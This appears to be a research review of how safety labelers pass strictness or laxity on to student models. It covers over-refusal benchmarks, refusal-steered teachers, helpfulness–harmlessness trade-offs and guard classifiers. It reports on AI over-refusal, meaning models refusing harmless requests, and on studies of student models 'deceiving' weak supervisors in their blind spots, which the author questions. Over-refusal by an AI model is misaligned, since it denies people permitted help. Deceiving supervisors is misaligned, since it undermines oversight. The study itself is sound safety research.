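Over-refusal benchmarks consist of harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. XSTest, one of the earliest, pairs them with similarly worded unsafe prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used five such benchmarks to test models after ordinary safety training. The last column shows how often one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B, refused.

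| Benchmark | Harmless prompts | Where they came from | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | People wrote and checked them | 34% |
| CoCoNot | 379 | GPT-4 expanded handwritten examples | 13% |
| OR-Bench | 1,319 | A Mixtral model built them around toxic words | 66% |
| OKTest | 300 | GPT-4 built them around toxic words, and people reviewed them | 13% |
| PHTest | 3,269 | An automatic search tool generated them | 20% |

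A single model refused between 13% and 66% of harmless prompts, depending on the benchmark. The benchmark that draws the most refusals also varies by model, and *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found several models that refuse much more often on XSTest than on OR-Bench. An experiment therefore has to test the labeler and student on the same prompts to show that the student inherited over-refusal.

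An evaluation of over-refusal also has to report how often models comply with harmful requests, since a model could avoid over-refusal completely by answering everything. In Lu and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a method called SCANS answered 87% of OR-Bench, while their own method answered 83%. But only 65% of the SCANS model's responses to harmful prompts were safe, compared with 81% for theirs. Conversely, *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that frequent refusals contributed to the low harmfulness scores of Claude models.

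Some newer benchmarks include both kinds of prompt. *RefusalBench* (2026) has 141 prompts about biological research and 15 separate controls that a model should refuse at least 95% of the time. With so few controls, a model that consistently answers one of them falls below that standard.

Harmful compliance is also harder to score than over-refusal. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, two automated judges agreed almost perfectly on over-refusal (a correlation of 0.99) but much less on harmful compliance (0.36). An experiment could therefore detect inherited over-refusal fairly reliably but give unclear results on inherited permissiveness.

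### Traits that small students took from their labelers

The closest experiment with a labeler weaker than its student tested other traits. In *Generalizing Trust*, a Harvard team used a 14-million-parameter Pythia model as the labeler and a 410-million-parameter one as the student. The team compared plain training with two variants. One added a term rewarding the trait when training only the labeler, and the other added it when training both models. The table shows whether the student did better than its labeler.

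| Trait | Plain training | Term for labeler only | Term for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on text in unfamiliar styles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accuracy on text altered to fool the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fairness | No | No | Yes |
| Privacy | No | No | No |

Despite the "no" for fairness, the student did pick up its labeler's level of fairness. The models predicted from census records whether a person earned over $50,000, and the team measured the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to do so. With plain training, the student was about as unfair as its labeler. When the labeler became fairer, the student did too, but it needed its own fairness training to become fairer than the labeler.

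The privacy result is simpler to explain, because the student had memorized its own training data, which the labeler's privacy training did nothing to protect. That training lowered the extraction rate, a measure of how much of its training data a model could reproduce, from 18% to 14% for the labeler but only from 45% to 44% for the student.

In this experiment, robustness is accuracy on difficult inputs, and a more capable model can draw on its own knowledge for that. Fairness depends on who gets the positive label, which the student has to learn from the labeler. Strictness seems more like fairness, because it is a tendency to label too many things "harmful". This suggests that a student could become more accurate than a strict labeler and still be too strict. But the models were tiny, and predicting income is very different from judging dangerous requests.

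We can also expect this from the mathematics of plain training. If we add a constant to all of the student's scores before they become probabilities, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that constant is the average of f(x) − w(x), where f(x) is the student's probability of harm and w(x) is the labeler's. The slope is zero at the minimum, so the student's average probability of harm on the training data equals the labeler's.

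The student and labeler don't necessarily flag the same prompts, because random errors mostly cancel out in the student. But if a strict labeler wrongly flags a random 31% of benign prompts, the student still gives a benign prompt a probability of harm of about 0.31. If a cautious developer lowered the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3, the student could then flag many benign prompts.

### SafeSteer's teacher and student

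A student can also learn from a teacher that refuses almost everything without becoming much stricter itself. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) made such a teacher by *activation steering*, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it runs. They calculated a vector associated with refusal by comparing the model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions. With the vector added, the model refused nearly everything, including a request for an easy way to clean a showerhead.

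The student was the same model without the vector. Its training confined the teacher's influence in two ways:

1. **Fifty tokens.** The team had the teacher refuse 160 harmless instructions and recorded which tokens the vector made much more likely. The 50 tokens that came up most often included words such as "illegal" and "unethical".
2. **Harmful prompts only.** The student wrote eight responses to each of 100 harmful prompts. At each position, training compared its probabilities for the 50 tokens with the teacher's and moved them closer together. It ignored the rest of the vocabulary.

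The team then tested the models on 805 harmless instructions.

| Model | Original | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.2% | 4.0% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.4% | 2.7% | 94.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.1% | 2.2% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.6% | 1.2% | 99.9% |

These rates come from a search for phrases such as "I cannot" and "not recommended", so they can include helpful answers with a warning. When a language model judged the responses, the teachers' refusal rates were 97–100%.

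Li and colleagues conclude that the students did not absorb the teachers' over-refusal. They clearly did not absorb most of it, but refusals rose from 18 to 32 in one Qwen student and from 11 to 22 in the other. These differences are small enough that chance could explain some of them. The instructions were also mostly easy, like "Who is Larry Page?" A model could answer all of those and still refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, and the team didn't test the students on XSTest or a similar benchmark.

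It isn't clear how much the restriction to 50 tokens helped. Training on the whole vocabulary lowered all four models' average scores in mathematics and programming, but the team reports no refusal rates for that version. The choice of prompts may have mattered more, because the student never trained on the teacher's refusals of harmless requests and so had little chance to copy them.

The steered teacher is also very different from a weak labeler. It has the same knowledge as the student, plus a vector that pushes it to refuse regardless of the request. As a classifier, it would get about half of a balanced set right, because it would call nearly everything harmful. SafeSteer works because the 100 training prompts came from a dataset whose creators had already labeled them unsafe. In weak-to-strong training, the weak labeler would have to pick out the unsafe prompts. If it included benign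 prompts containing the word "kill", the student would learn to refuse those too.

### Dispositions passed on by larger teachers

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, varied a teacher's tolerance of harm while keeping its capability nearly constant. They made one version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 more accepting of harm to people and another more inclined to avoid it. Both versions and the original then answered ordinary science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen trained students with 7 or 8 billion parameters on correct answers to the same questions, so the training data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

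The test was ManagerBench, in which a model acting as a manager must choose between achieving its goal and avoiding a risk of harm to people. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model avoided the harm.

| | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher itself | 24.9 | 50.6 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B student | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
| Granite-4.1-8B student | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 |

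The two altered teachers were 31.4 points apart, and their Qwen students were 27.7 points apart, so 88% of the difference reappeared in the students. For Granite students, the share was 75%. These students had the largest differences, and a second family of teachers, based on Mistral, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

ManagerBench also tests for excessive caution by including cases in which only property is at risk. Students of the harm-avoiding Qwen3 teacher became more cautious in those cases after training. Training had therefore made them more cautious in general, not just better at recognizing danger to people.

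On benchmarks of harmful requests, Tang and Yen found no consistent difference between the students. This is weak evidence that refusal habits don't pass from teacher to student, because the Qwen3 teachers barely differed in those habits. The harm-accepting teacher complied with 5.5% of the requests on HarmBench and the harm-avoiding one with 5.0%.

Later preference training on safety data reduced the difference but didn't remove it. Before this training, the Qwen student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm 14.6 points less often than the student of the original teacher. Afterward, the difference was 12.8 points. For Granite, it fell from 16.6 to 7.0 points.

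These teachers were larger than their students and wrote full answers, which contain much more information than a safe/unsafe label. When the students wrote their own answers and the teacher only scored the individual tokens, the difference in harm avoidance between students of the two altered teachers shrank to 7.4 points for Qwen and 9.1 for Granite. A single label per prompt might pass on even less, since it contains less information than token scores.

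Whether a student inherits a conditional habit may also depend on the form of supervision. The teachers in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) refused almost every time a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this habit, while students trained on the teachers' scores for every possible next token could inherit much more. Soft labels might similarly pass on more of a labeler's habits than hard labels do, though the experiment didn't involve harm labels.

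However, a student's refusals don't always come from its teacher. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that models trained on a reasoning model's output refused 32% of benign moral questions, compared with 0.5% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. These are averages over different models, so we can't tell from them whether the extra refusals were inherited from the teacher or were a side effect of the training.

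### Over-refusal under correct labels

Lu and colleagues traced over-refusal to the student. They fine-tuned three pretrained models on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 toxic prompts with refusals. The training data contained no refusals of harmless requests, yet all three models refused over 20% of prompts that only looked toxic.

Lu and colleagues' explanation is that training on one prompt also changes the model's response to similar prompts. They measured similarity with a *kernel*, K(x′, x), which compares the two prompts' gradients, meaning the directions in which each would change the model's parameters. After a small training step on a refusal of x, the change in the probability of refusing x′ is roughly proportional to K(x′, x). Toxic prompts and prompts that only seem toxic had high similarity throughout safety training. Because this similarity changed little,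 they conclude that it comes from pretraining.

The measurement used only 25 prompts of each kind, and both the toxic and the seemingly toxic prompts came from XSTest. XSTest deliberately words its safe and unsafe prompts similarly, so some of the similarity may come from the benchmark.

Their experiment with a remedy is stronger evidence. They first trained the model to separate its activations for 500 toxic prompts from those for 250 seemingly toxic ones, then ran safety training on the same data as before. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on OR-Bench fell from 66% to 29%, while its share of safe responses to harmful prompts barely changed (95% to 94%). Two students can therefore learn from identical refusals and over-refuse at very different rates. But the remedy requires correct labels for those 750 prompts, and a strict labeler would probably mislabel many of the seemingly toxic ones.

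Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, studied what happens when the training data also include correct answers to seemingly toxic prompts. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, toxic and seemingly toxic prompts looked distinct in a middle layer but overlapped more in later layers. The model may therefore represent the difference but partly lose it before responding.

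The team also describes how harmful prompts can pull harmless ones toward refusal. Let m be the log-probability of refusing a harmless prompt minus that of answering it helpfully. A training step of size η on harmful prompts, with average gradient g_harm, changes m by approximately

η · (g_refuse − g_help) · g_harm

where g_refuse and g_help are the gradients for refusing and answering the harmless prompt. In the team's measurements, the harmful gradients were more similar to g_refuse than to g_help, which tends to make the change positive. Training on the correct answer pushes back, but it may not fully compensate.

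Some refusals of harmless requests may also have little to do with perceived harm. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals for safety with refusals because the model doesn't know the answer. The directions in the models' activations for the two kinds of refusal were closely aligned, with a peak cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means the same direction. Training a student to refuse harmful requests might therefore also affect how readily it declines questions it finds difficult.

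### Harmful requests that the labeler misses

The evidence on what labelers miss is more scattered. The raters in DICES rated as safe many conversations that safety experts considered unsafe, and Ye and colleagues give one example of an unsafe prompt that both labeler and student missed. To find out whether students catch such cases, an experiment would have to count how many the student flags among the harmful prompts that the labeler marked safe.

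The similarity that causes over-refusal could also lead a student to refuse kinds of harm that its labeler doesn't recognize. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, 1,000 refusals were enough for the two larger models to respond safely to over 90% of harmful prompts from other sources.

A harmful prompt that the labeler misses is a harder case in weak-to-strong training, because the student sees it labeled "safe". Suppose the labeler flags 1,000 harmful prompts but passes 100 requests for help with polite, plausible scams. Suppose also that each flagged prompt affects how the student judges a scam request a fifth as much as another scam request does. The flagged prompts then initially push the student toward flagging the scam requests with a strength of about 200, against 100 from the "safe" labels. Once the student has learned the flagged prompts, their influence fades, and the mislabeled requests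 account for more of the remaining loss. The student might therefore flag the scam requests early in training and pass them later, which fits Burns and colleagues' finding that students copy some errors late.

### Testing a strict, a neutral and a lax labeler

An experiment on strictness could use a simple design:

1. Train a small model on gold labels for harmful, clearly benign and borderline benign prompts.
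2. Make a strict and a lax version by adding a constant to its scores or subtracting one. This changes how much the labeler flags but not how it ranks prompts.
3. Add a neutral labeler with the same accuracy. It has to be slightly worse at ranking prompts, because moving the cut-off away from the middle costs the other two some accuracy.
4. Train a copy of the same larger model on each labeler's verdicts, with several random seeds.
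5. Measure both error rates for every labeler and student, and for the larger model before training and after training on gold labels.

Suppose half the prompts are harmful, and the strict and lax labelers' scores for harmful and harmless prompts follow normal distributions whose means are two standard deviations apart. The strict labeler's cut-off is half a standard deviation below the midpoint between the means, and the lax labeler's is half a standard deviation above it. All three labelers are about 81% accurate. Suppose also that the students separate the classes by three standard deviations, as well as the ceiling model does, but each flags the same share of prompts as its labeler.

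| Labeler | Labeler flags benign | Labeler misses harmful | Student flags benign | Student misses harmful | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 31% | 7% | 25% | 1% | 0.47 |
| Neutral | 19% | 19% | 7% | 7% | 1.00 |
| Lax | 7% | 31% | 1% | 25% | 0.47 |

The strict labeler's student flags a quarter of benign prompts and the lax labeler's student misses a quarter of harmful ones, yet both have the same performance gap recovered (PGR). If students inherited none of their labelers' strictness, all three would have error rates of about 7%.

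A simple way to measure inheritance is to divide the difference in over-refusal between the strict and lax labelers' students by the difference between the labelers. This ratio is 1 in this example and would be 0 without inheritance. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) uses a similar ratio for teachers steered to refuse less, and tests five steering strengths. Varying the labeler's strictness in the same way would show whether students inherit small biases as readily as large ones.

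As in Lu and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on gold labels shows how much over-refusal comes from the student's own representations. If that model also flags 20% of borderline prompts, a strict labeler causes only part of its student's over-refusal.

A second version could make the labeler strict about a single topic, such as medicines, which may need a different remedy. If a student is too strict about everything, 100 benign prompts with gold labels would be enough to notice that it flags about a quarter of them, and a developer can then raise its cut-off. If the only harmless questions it flags are about medicines, raising the cut-off for every topic would let more harmful requests through, so the developer would need to correct the labels on that topic.

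## The balance of helpfulness and harmlessness learned from a weak labeler

A labeler can have a good reason to be strict. If it can't tell dangerous requests from harmless ones that look similar, refusing all of them may do less damage than answering all of them. A student that can tell them apart doesn't need that caution, but it may learn it from the labels anyway.

### When refusing costs less than answering

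Let p be the probability that a request is harmful. Answering a harmful request costs C_h, refusing a benign one costs C_r, and correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost is then p · C_h for answering and (1 − p) · C_r for refusing. Refusing costs less when p · C_h > (1 − p) · C_r, which rearranges to

p > C_r / (C_r + C_h)

Suppose a labeler gets 100 requests about household chemicals. It has learned that 25% of such requests are harmful but can't tell which ones, so p is 0.25 for each. If answering a harmful request is four times as bad as refusing a benign one, the threshold for refusal is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, and the labeler refuses all 100. This produces 75 needless refusals, but answering everything would be as bad as 100 needless refusals (25 × 4). If answering a harmful request is only twice as bad, the threshold is 1/3, and the labeler answers all 100 requests, including the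 25 harmful ones.

Each decision is the best the labeler can make with the information it has. A student that recognized the 25 harmful requests could refuse only those, but the labels don't distinguish them from the rest. The student is trained on 100 refusals in one case and 100 answers in the other, so it learns a balance that suits a labeler that can't tell which requests are harmful.

Even a student with imperfect knowledge should decide differently from the labeler. Suppose the student can sort the requests into a suspicious group of 30, with 20 harmful, and an ordinary group of 70, with 5 harmful. The table measures losses in units of one needless refusal.

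| | Refusals at 4 to 1 | Cost | Refusals at 2 to 1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler, or a student that copies it | 100 | 75 | 0 | 50 |
| Student that uses its own two groups | 30 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Student that recognizes every harmful request | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

The probability of harm is 0.67 in the suspicious group and 0.07 in the ordinary one, and both thresholds lie between these values. The student's best decisions are therefore the same at either cost ratio, while the labeler's best decisions change from refusing everything to answering everything. The student's consistency matters because people are unlikely to agree on the exact ratio.

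It might help to collect the labeler's probabilities instead of its decisions, and apply the refusal threshold only after training. A student that matched the probabilities exactly would still give every request 0.25. But one that imitated them imperfectly might give the harmful requests 0.55 and the benign ones 0.15, keeping the average at 0.25, and either threshold would then separate them. If all 100 labels were "refuse" instead, training would push every score toward 1. No published experiment seems to have compared these two kinds of label on requests that the labeler can't tell apart.

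### Adding helpfulness to the training data

Harmlessness preferences penalize harmful answers but not needless refusals, because a refusal is usually the less harmful answer even when the request is benign. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on Anthropic's human preferences. Those trained only on harmlessness preferences chose correctly on 98.7% of the XSTest prompts that a model should refuse, but on only 5.8% of those that it should answer. They learned to prefer refusals from gold labels, without any weak labeler.

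Developers therefore add helpfulness preferences, but the two goals interfere with each other. Tanwar and Atanasova tested models with both goals on items that at least one of their single-goal models got right. The models with both goals got only 62% of these right on harmlessness tasks and 57% on helpfulness tasks, when guessing between two answers would get 50%. Nearly half of the neurons that they linked to either goal were linked to both. Copying the activity of these shared neurons from a single-goal model into a model with both goals moved the second model toward that single goal.

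Yang and colleagues examined where such losses fall when the harmlessness labels come from a weak model. They published the study in 2024, revised it in 2025, and trained three versions of each student:

1. **No conflict.** The student learned only from the weak labeler's harmlessness labels.
2. **Explicit conflict.** Whenever the student favored the more harmful answer, an additional loss term pushed it further in that direction.
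3. **Helpfulness conflict.** The student also trained on 4,000 helpfulness pairs with gold labels.

They call the harmlessness that a student loses to a second goal the *conflict tax*. Let T be the set of test pairs on which the no-conflict student chose the less harmful answer and the student with a second goal didn't. The *deception score* is the share of T that the ceiling model knows and the labeler doesn't:

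deception score = |{x ∈ T : m_ceiling(x) ≥ 0.75 > m_weak(x)}| / |T|

Here m(x) is the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, and the bars count pairs. A model "knows" a pair if m(x) is at least 0.75. If helpfulness training made a student lose 200 pairs, and the ceiling model knew 80 of them that the labeler did not, the score would be 0.4.

For the GPT-2 and OPT reward models, all the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, especially when the smallest GPT-2 was the labeler. Scores were higher when the student was more capable and the labeler was less capable.

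Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in students trained to write answers with direct preference optimization (DPO) or a similar method, SimPO. These students included Mistral-7B and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. The pattern also held when the cut-off for counting a pair as known was 0.70, 0.80 or 0.85. The researchers ran each experiment once.

The paper treats any positive score as a sign of deception, because a student should first lose the pairs that it doesn't know, and only at the end those that it knows but its labeler doesn't. But the score should be compared with what random losses would give, which is 0.4 if 40% of the pairs that the student could lose are known only to the ceiling model.

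### Whether "deception" is the right word

Yang and colleagues print one example in full. A user asks for ways to steal electricity from a utility company. One answer lists methods, and the other recommends assistance programs and other legal options. These are the probabilities that each model gave to the second answer:

| Model | Probability |
|---|---|
| Labeler (GPT-2) | 0.43 |
| Ceiling model (Mistral-7B with gold labels) | 0.99 |
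| Student, no conflict | 0.53 |
| Student, helpfulness conflict | 0.30 |

This pair counts as one the strong model knows because the ceiling model scored 0.99 on it. But the student is a separate copy that had no gold labels for harmlessness, and without a conflict it barely preferred the correct answer. Helpfulness training then reversed that preference. This doesn't look much like a model hiding what it knows.

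A simpler explanation is that weak labels carry the least information where the labeler is ignorant, so another goal wins most easily there. For soft labels, the slope of the training loss is p − q, where p is now the student's probability for the less harmful answer and q is the labeler's. Suppose that helpfulness data add a constant push of strength g toward the more harmful answer. Training then settles where p − q + g = 0, which means p = q − g. With g at 0.1:

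- If the labeler is sure (q = 0.95), the student ends at 0.85 and still chooses correctly.
- If the labeler is unsure (q = 0.55), the student ends at 0.45 and chooses wrongly.

The student fails only on the pair the labeler was unsure about, though its only information about the labeler is the labels. Hard labels can have the same effect. If the labeler is right on only 55% of a group of similar pairs, the labels for that group average 0.55. This could explain why Yang and colleagues also found positive scores when the students were trained only on the labeler's choices.

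This explanation also fits the failure of the remedies that Yang and colleagues tried. They kept only the training pairs on which the labeler gave the correct answer a probability of at least 0.75, and reduced the helpfulness data to the same number of pairs, but the scores didn't improve. Giving less weight to low-confidence labels also did little. Yang and colleagues suspect that students can detect gaps in their labelers' knowledge in some deeper way. But filtering also removes the labels for difficult pairs, so the student has less to counteract the helpfulness data on those pairs.

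Adding an intermediate model helped somewhat. The weak model labeled data for a medium-sized model, which then labeled data for Mistral-7B. Accuracy rose and the deception score fell, though the score stayed well above zero. The intermediate model probably gave firmer labels on some pairs that the weak model couldn't judge.

Lang and colleagues' method might help for the same reason. The student uses its own answers where they are probably more accurate than the labeler's. They mention deception as a remaining concern but haven't tested the method on conflicting goals.

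Yang and colleagues' best argument that the tendency to deceive grows is that, with the largest GPT-2 as labeler, the deception score grew faster than the share of test pairs that only the ceiling model knew. This could also happen if losses concentrate on pairs that the labeler doesn't know. Suppose such pairs make up 40% of the test, and a more capable ceiling model knows three quarters of them instead of half. The share of the test that only the ceiling model knows then rises from 20% to 30%, while the score rises from 0.50 to 0.75. Both rise by half in relative terms, so a steeper line on a chart isn't enough to show that the student's behavior changed.

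*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar errors without a second goal. Llama 3.2 3B labeled harmlessness pairs for the student, Llama 3.1 8B. Each model was trained either by imitating preferred answers or by reinforcement learning against a reward model. The paper's *blind-spot deception* score is the share of the student's mistakes where the student gave the correct answer a probability below 0.25 and the labeler gave it a probability between 0.25 and 0.75.

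| Labeler's training | Student's training | PKU-SafeRLHF | Anthropic Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Imitation | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| Imitation | Reinforcement | 0.019 | 0.162 |
| Reinforcement | Imitation | 0.006 | 0.040 |
| Reinforcement | Reinforcement | 0.457 | 0.073 |

The labeler's training had a large effect, but when the student was trained with reinforcement learning, the effect went in opposite directions on the two datasets. The eight students also chose wrongly on 47–56% of the 5,000 test pairs, about as often as random guessing would. There is little evidence that they could identify the correct answers, so "deception" seems even less apt here.

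None of this rules out deception in more capable models. Better evidence of deception would be a student that still represented the correct answer internally, or gave it when a more capable supervisor was checking. But even without deception, these losses are dangerous because they occur where the labeler is least able to notice them.

### Both kinds of label from one weak model

In Yang and colleagues' helpfulness experiments, the helpfulness labels were gold and only the harmlessness labels were weak. This gave helpfulness an advantage, because gold labels always push the student fully toward the correct answer, while unconfident weak labels push it less. Yang and colleagues leave to future work the case in which one weak model supplies both kinds of label. The advantage might then go to whichever goal the weak model judged more confidently. If it was better at spotting danger than at judging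 usefulness, the student could learn to refuse too much.

No published experiment seems to directly measure the balance of helpfulness and harmlessness that a student model learns from a weak labeler. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) comes closest, building on *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2024). Its labelers, with 125 million or 0.5 billion parameters, learned from human labels for 30% of Anthropic's preference data, then labeled the rest for students with 1.3 or 7 billion parameters. Whether trained on harmlessness, helpfulness or both together, students did better with the most confident 30% of the weak labels than with a full set of human labels.

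The student was evaluated by how often a separate reward model scored its answer above that of the same model before preference training. This measure can't show the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, because a student could raise its score by becoming more helpful while also becoming more permissive. The result is also consistent with Yang and colleagues' failure with filtering, since confident labels can improve answers on average while the other goal still decides the difficult pairs.

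Afzali and colleagues also propose keeping all the weak labels but weighting each pair by the labeler's confidence:

weight = 2 · (q − 0.5)

Here q is the labeler's probability for the answer it prefers. With mixed data, this weighting can unintentionally change the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. If q is typically 0.80 on helpfulness pairs and 0.65 on harmlessness pairs, the weights are 0.6 and 0.3, so each helpfulness pair counts twice as much as a harmlessness pair. Developers could avoid this by rescaling the weights so that each goal has the total weight they want.

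### Separate reward and cost models

Another option is to learn the two goals separately and combine them later. In *Safe RLHF*, annotators marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A reward model R learned the helpfulness rankings, and a *cost model* C learned the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. C was trained to give unsafe answers a cost above zero and safe ones a cost below zero.

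The chatbot then trains to

maximize E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

where E is the average over its answers. The developer chooses d, and a larger d demands safer answers. In practice, training maximizes E[R] − λ · (E[C] + d) and keeps adjusting λ, which rises when the average cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. λ plays a similar role to the ratio C_h/C_r in the refusal threshold, since it sets how much helpfulness the chatbot should give up to avoid harm.

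After three rounds of this training, crowdworkers judged 2.5% of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, to be harmful, down from 53.1%. Human raters also found its answers more helpful. The Peking University group compared the adjustable weight on cost, λ, with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low fixed weights sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness for the other, and the middle values of 1 and 2 improved both less than the adjustable weight did. When annotators gave only one overall preference, harmlessness improved much less.

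However, the limit applies only to the average cost. If d is 0, a chatbot could meet the limit with 90 answers that each have a cost of −1 and 10 seriously harmful answers that each have a cost of 9. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that *Safe RLHF* doesn't guarantee that the trained model stays within its limit, and proposes a version with a probabilistic guarantee. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model writes, without changing the model.

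*Safe RLHF* used labels from people. With a weak labeler, training separate reward and cost models wouldn't supply the knowledge the labeler lacks. If a weak cost model assigned the same cost to answering each of the 100 chemical requests, no value of λ could distinguish the 25 harmful ones. The advantage would come from a strong cost model that learned from the weak labels and judged harm better than its labeler. The developer could then choose a cost limit that suits the strong model's knowledge without collecting new labels.

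### Preference vectors

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, set the balance after training, by adding and subtracting model parameters:

1. They train four copies of a model with DPO. One learns to be helpful and one harmless. The other two learn the opposite, because the preferred and rejected answers in their data have traded places.
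2. They subtract the unhelpful model's parameters from the helpful model's, and the harmful model's from the harmless model's. The differences are the two *preference vectors*, v_help and v_harmless.
3. They add both vectors to the original model: θ = θ_base + a · v_help + b · v_harmless.

A developer can change a and b in seconds without retraining. Varying them between −1 and 1 in Llama 3.1 8B changed helpfulness and harmlessness smoothly.

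With both coefficients set to 1, they compared the method with *Safe RLHF*, Reward Soup and BFPO. Reward Soup trains one model per goal by reinforcement learning and averages the models' parameters, while BFPO merges the two goals into a single ranking. The refusal rates are for Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA, a set of harmless factual questions. The win rates come from people who ranked the methods' answers.

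| Method | Refused harmless questions | Win rate, helpfulness | Win rate, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe RLHF* | 21.2% | 31.8% | 55.0% |
| Reward Soup | 18.9% | 38.4% | 58.6% |
| BFPO | 6.5% | 52.3% | 34.1% |
| Preference vectors | 10.1% | 77.5% | 52.2% |

Preference vectors were by far the most helpful method and nearly as harmless as the two reinforcement learning methods, with about half as many needless refusals. But with the same coefficients, refusal rates on harmless questions across three base models were 70–83% when the vectors came from models trained by reinforcement learning, compared with 10–26% when they came from models trained with DPO. The goals can also still interfere with each other. Adding vectors for honesty and psychological support to Llama 3.2 3B lowered its helpfulness score from 1.39 to 1.01 and its harmlessness score from 3.59 to 2.67. Liang and colleagues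 acknowledge that they have no principled way to choose the coefficients.

They also used human labels. Subtracting one model from the other should cancel changes that both kinds of training cause, such as a shift in format. It wouldn't cancel a labeler's mistakes, because the reversed data contain the same mistakes in reverse. If a weak labeler refused all 100 chemical requests, the harmlessness vector would push the student toward refusing all of them. A smaller b would weaken the 25 justified refusals along with the 75 needless ones, though the needless ones might disappear first if the original model was already more likely to refuse the harmful requests. A developer could check this by lowering b in small steps and counting the needless refusals and the harmful requests answered at each step.

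## Safety classifiers trained on labels from language models

Developers already train many models on other models' judgments of harm. These models are usually safety classifiers, or *guard models*, which screen a chatbot's incoming requests and outgoing answers. In most of these systems, the labeler is larger and more capable than the classifier, the reverse of weak-to-strong training. With a few partial exceptions, they are therefore better evidence of how a labeler's mistakes spread than of how many of those mistakes the classifier can correct.

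### From a written policy to a classifier

The details vary, but most developers go through six steps:

1. They write down what counts as harmful. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) uses over 300 lines for harassment alone. At Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, also list permitted content, such as the properties of household chemicals, to limit over-refusal.
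2. They collect prompts from real chats or have a model write them. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) pairs unsafe requests with safe ones of the same form, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the classifier doesn't treat the word "make" as a sign of danger.
3. A language model labels each item according to the policy. In Anthropic's system, a model writes queries to fit a given category of the policy, so the category already supplies the label.
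4. They filter or check the labels. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) has several models vote and drops items where they confidently contradict the label. This removes some mistakes, but probably also some of the hardest correct examples.
5. They fine-tune a model, usually a smaller one, to reproduce the labels.
6. They choose the score at which the classifier blocks a request or answer.

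Human checks in the fourth step can be very small. For *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), two people reviewed 128 items; one agreed with all 128 labels and the other with 127. If a mistaken rule affected 1% of the dataset, a sample of that size would have a 28% chance of including none of the affected items.

Adjusting the classifier's threshold can offset a labeler's general strictness, but not strictness about a single topic such as medicines. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) set the threshold so that the classifier refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chats.

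### Six systems compared

Safety classifiers differ a lot in how much of the labeling is done by people. For Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024), models wrote most of the prompts, but three people labeled every item. For *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), people labeled whole conversations and three language models labeled many of the responses. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) relied mainly on GPT-4 for its labels. *HarmAug* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2024) trained a classifier small enough to run on a phone, using the judgments of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta.

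The last column gives *F1* scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for the prompts in WildGuard's test set, which people labeled. F1 is 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful and recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags.

| Classifier | Labeler | Parameters | Training data | Human part in the labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
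| WildGuard | Mainly GPT-4 | 7B | 86,759 items | Audit of 500 labels | 88.9 |
| AegisGuard | People and three language models | 8B | 34,248 items, including the test set | At least three annotations per item | 82.1 |
| ShieldGemma | People | 2B, 9B, 27B | 10,500 items | Three raters per item | 54.2 (9B) |
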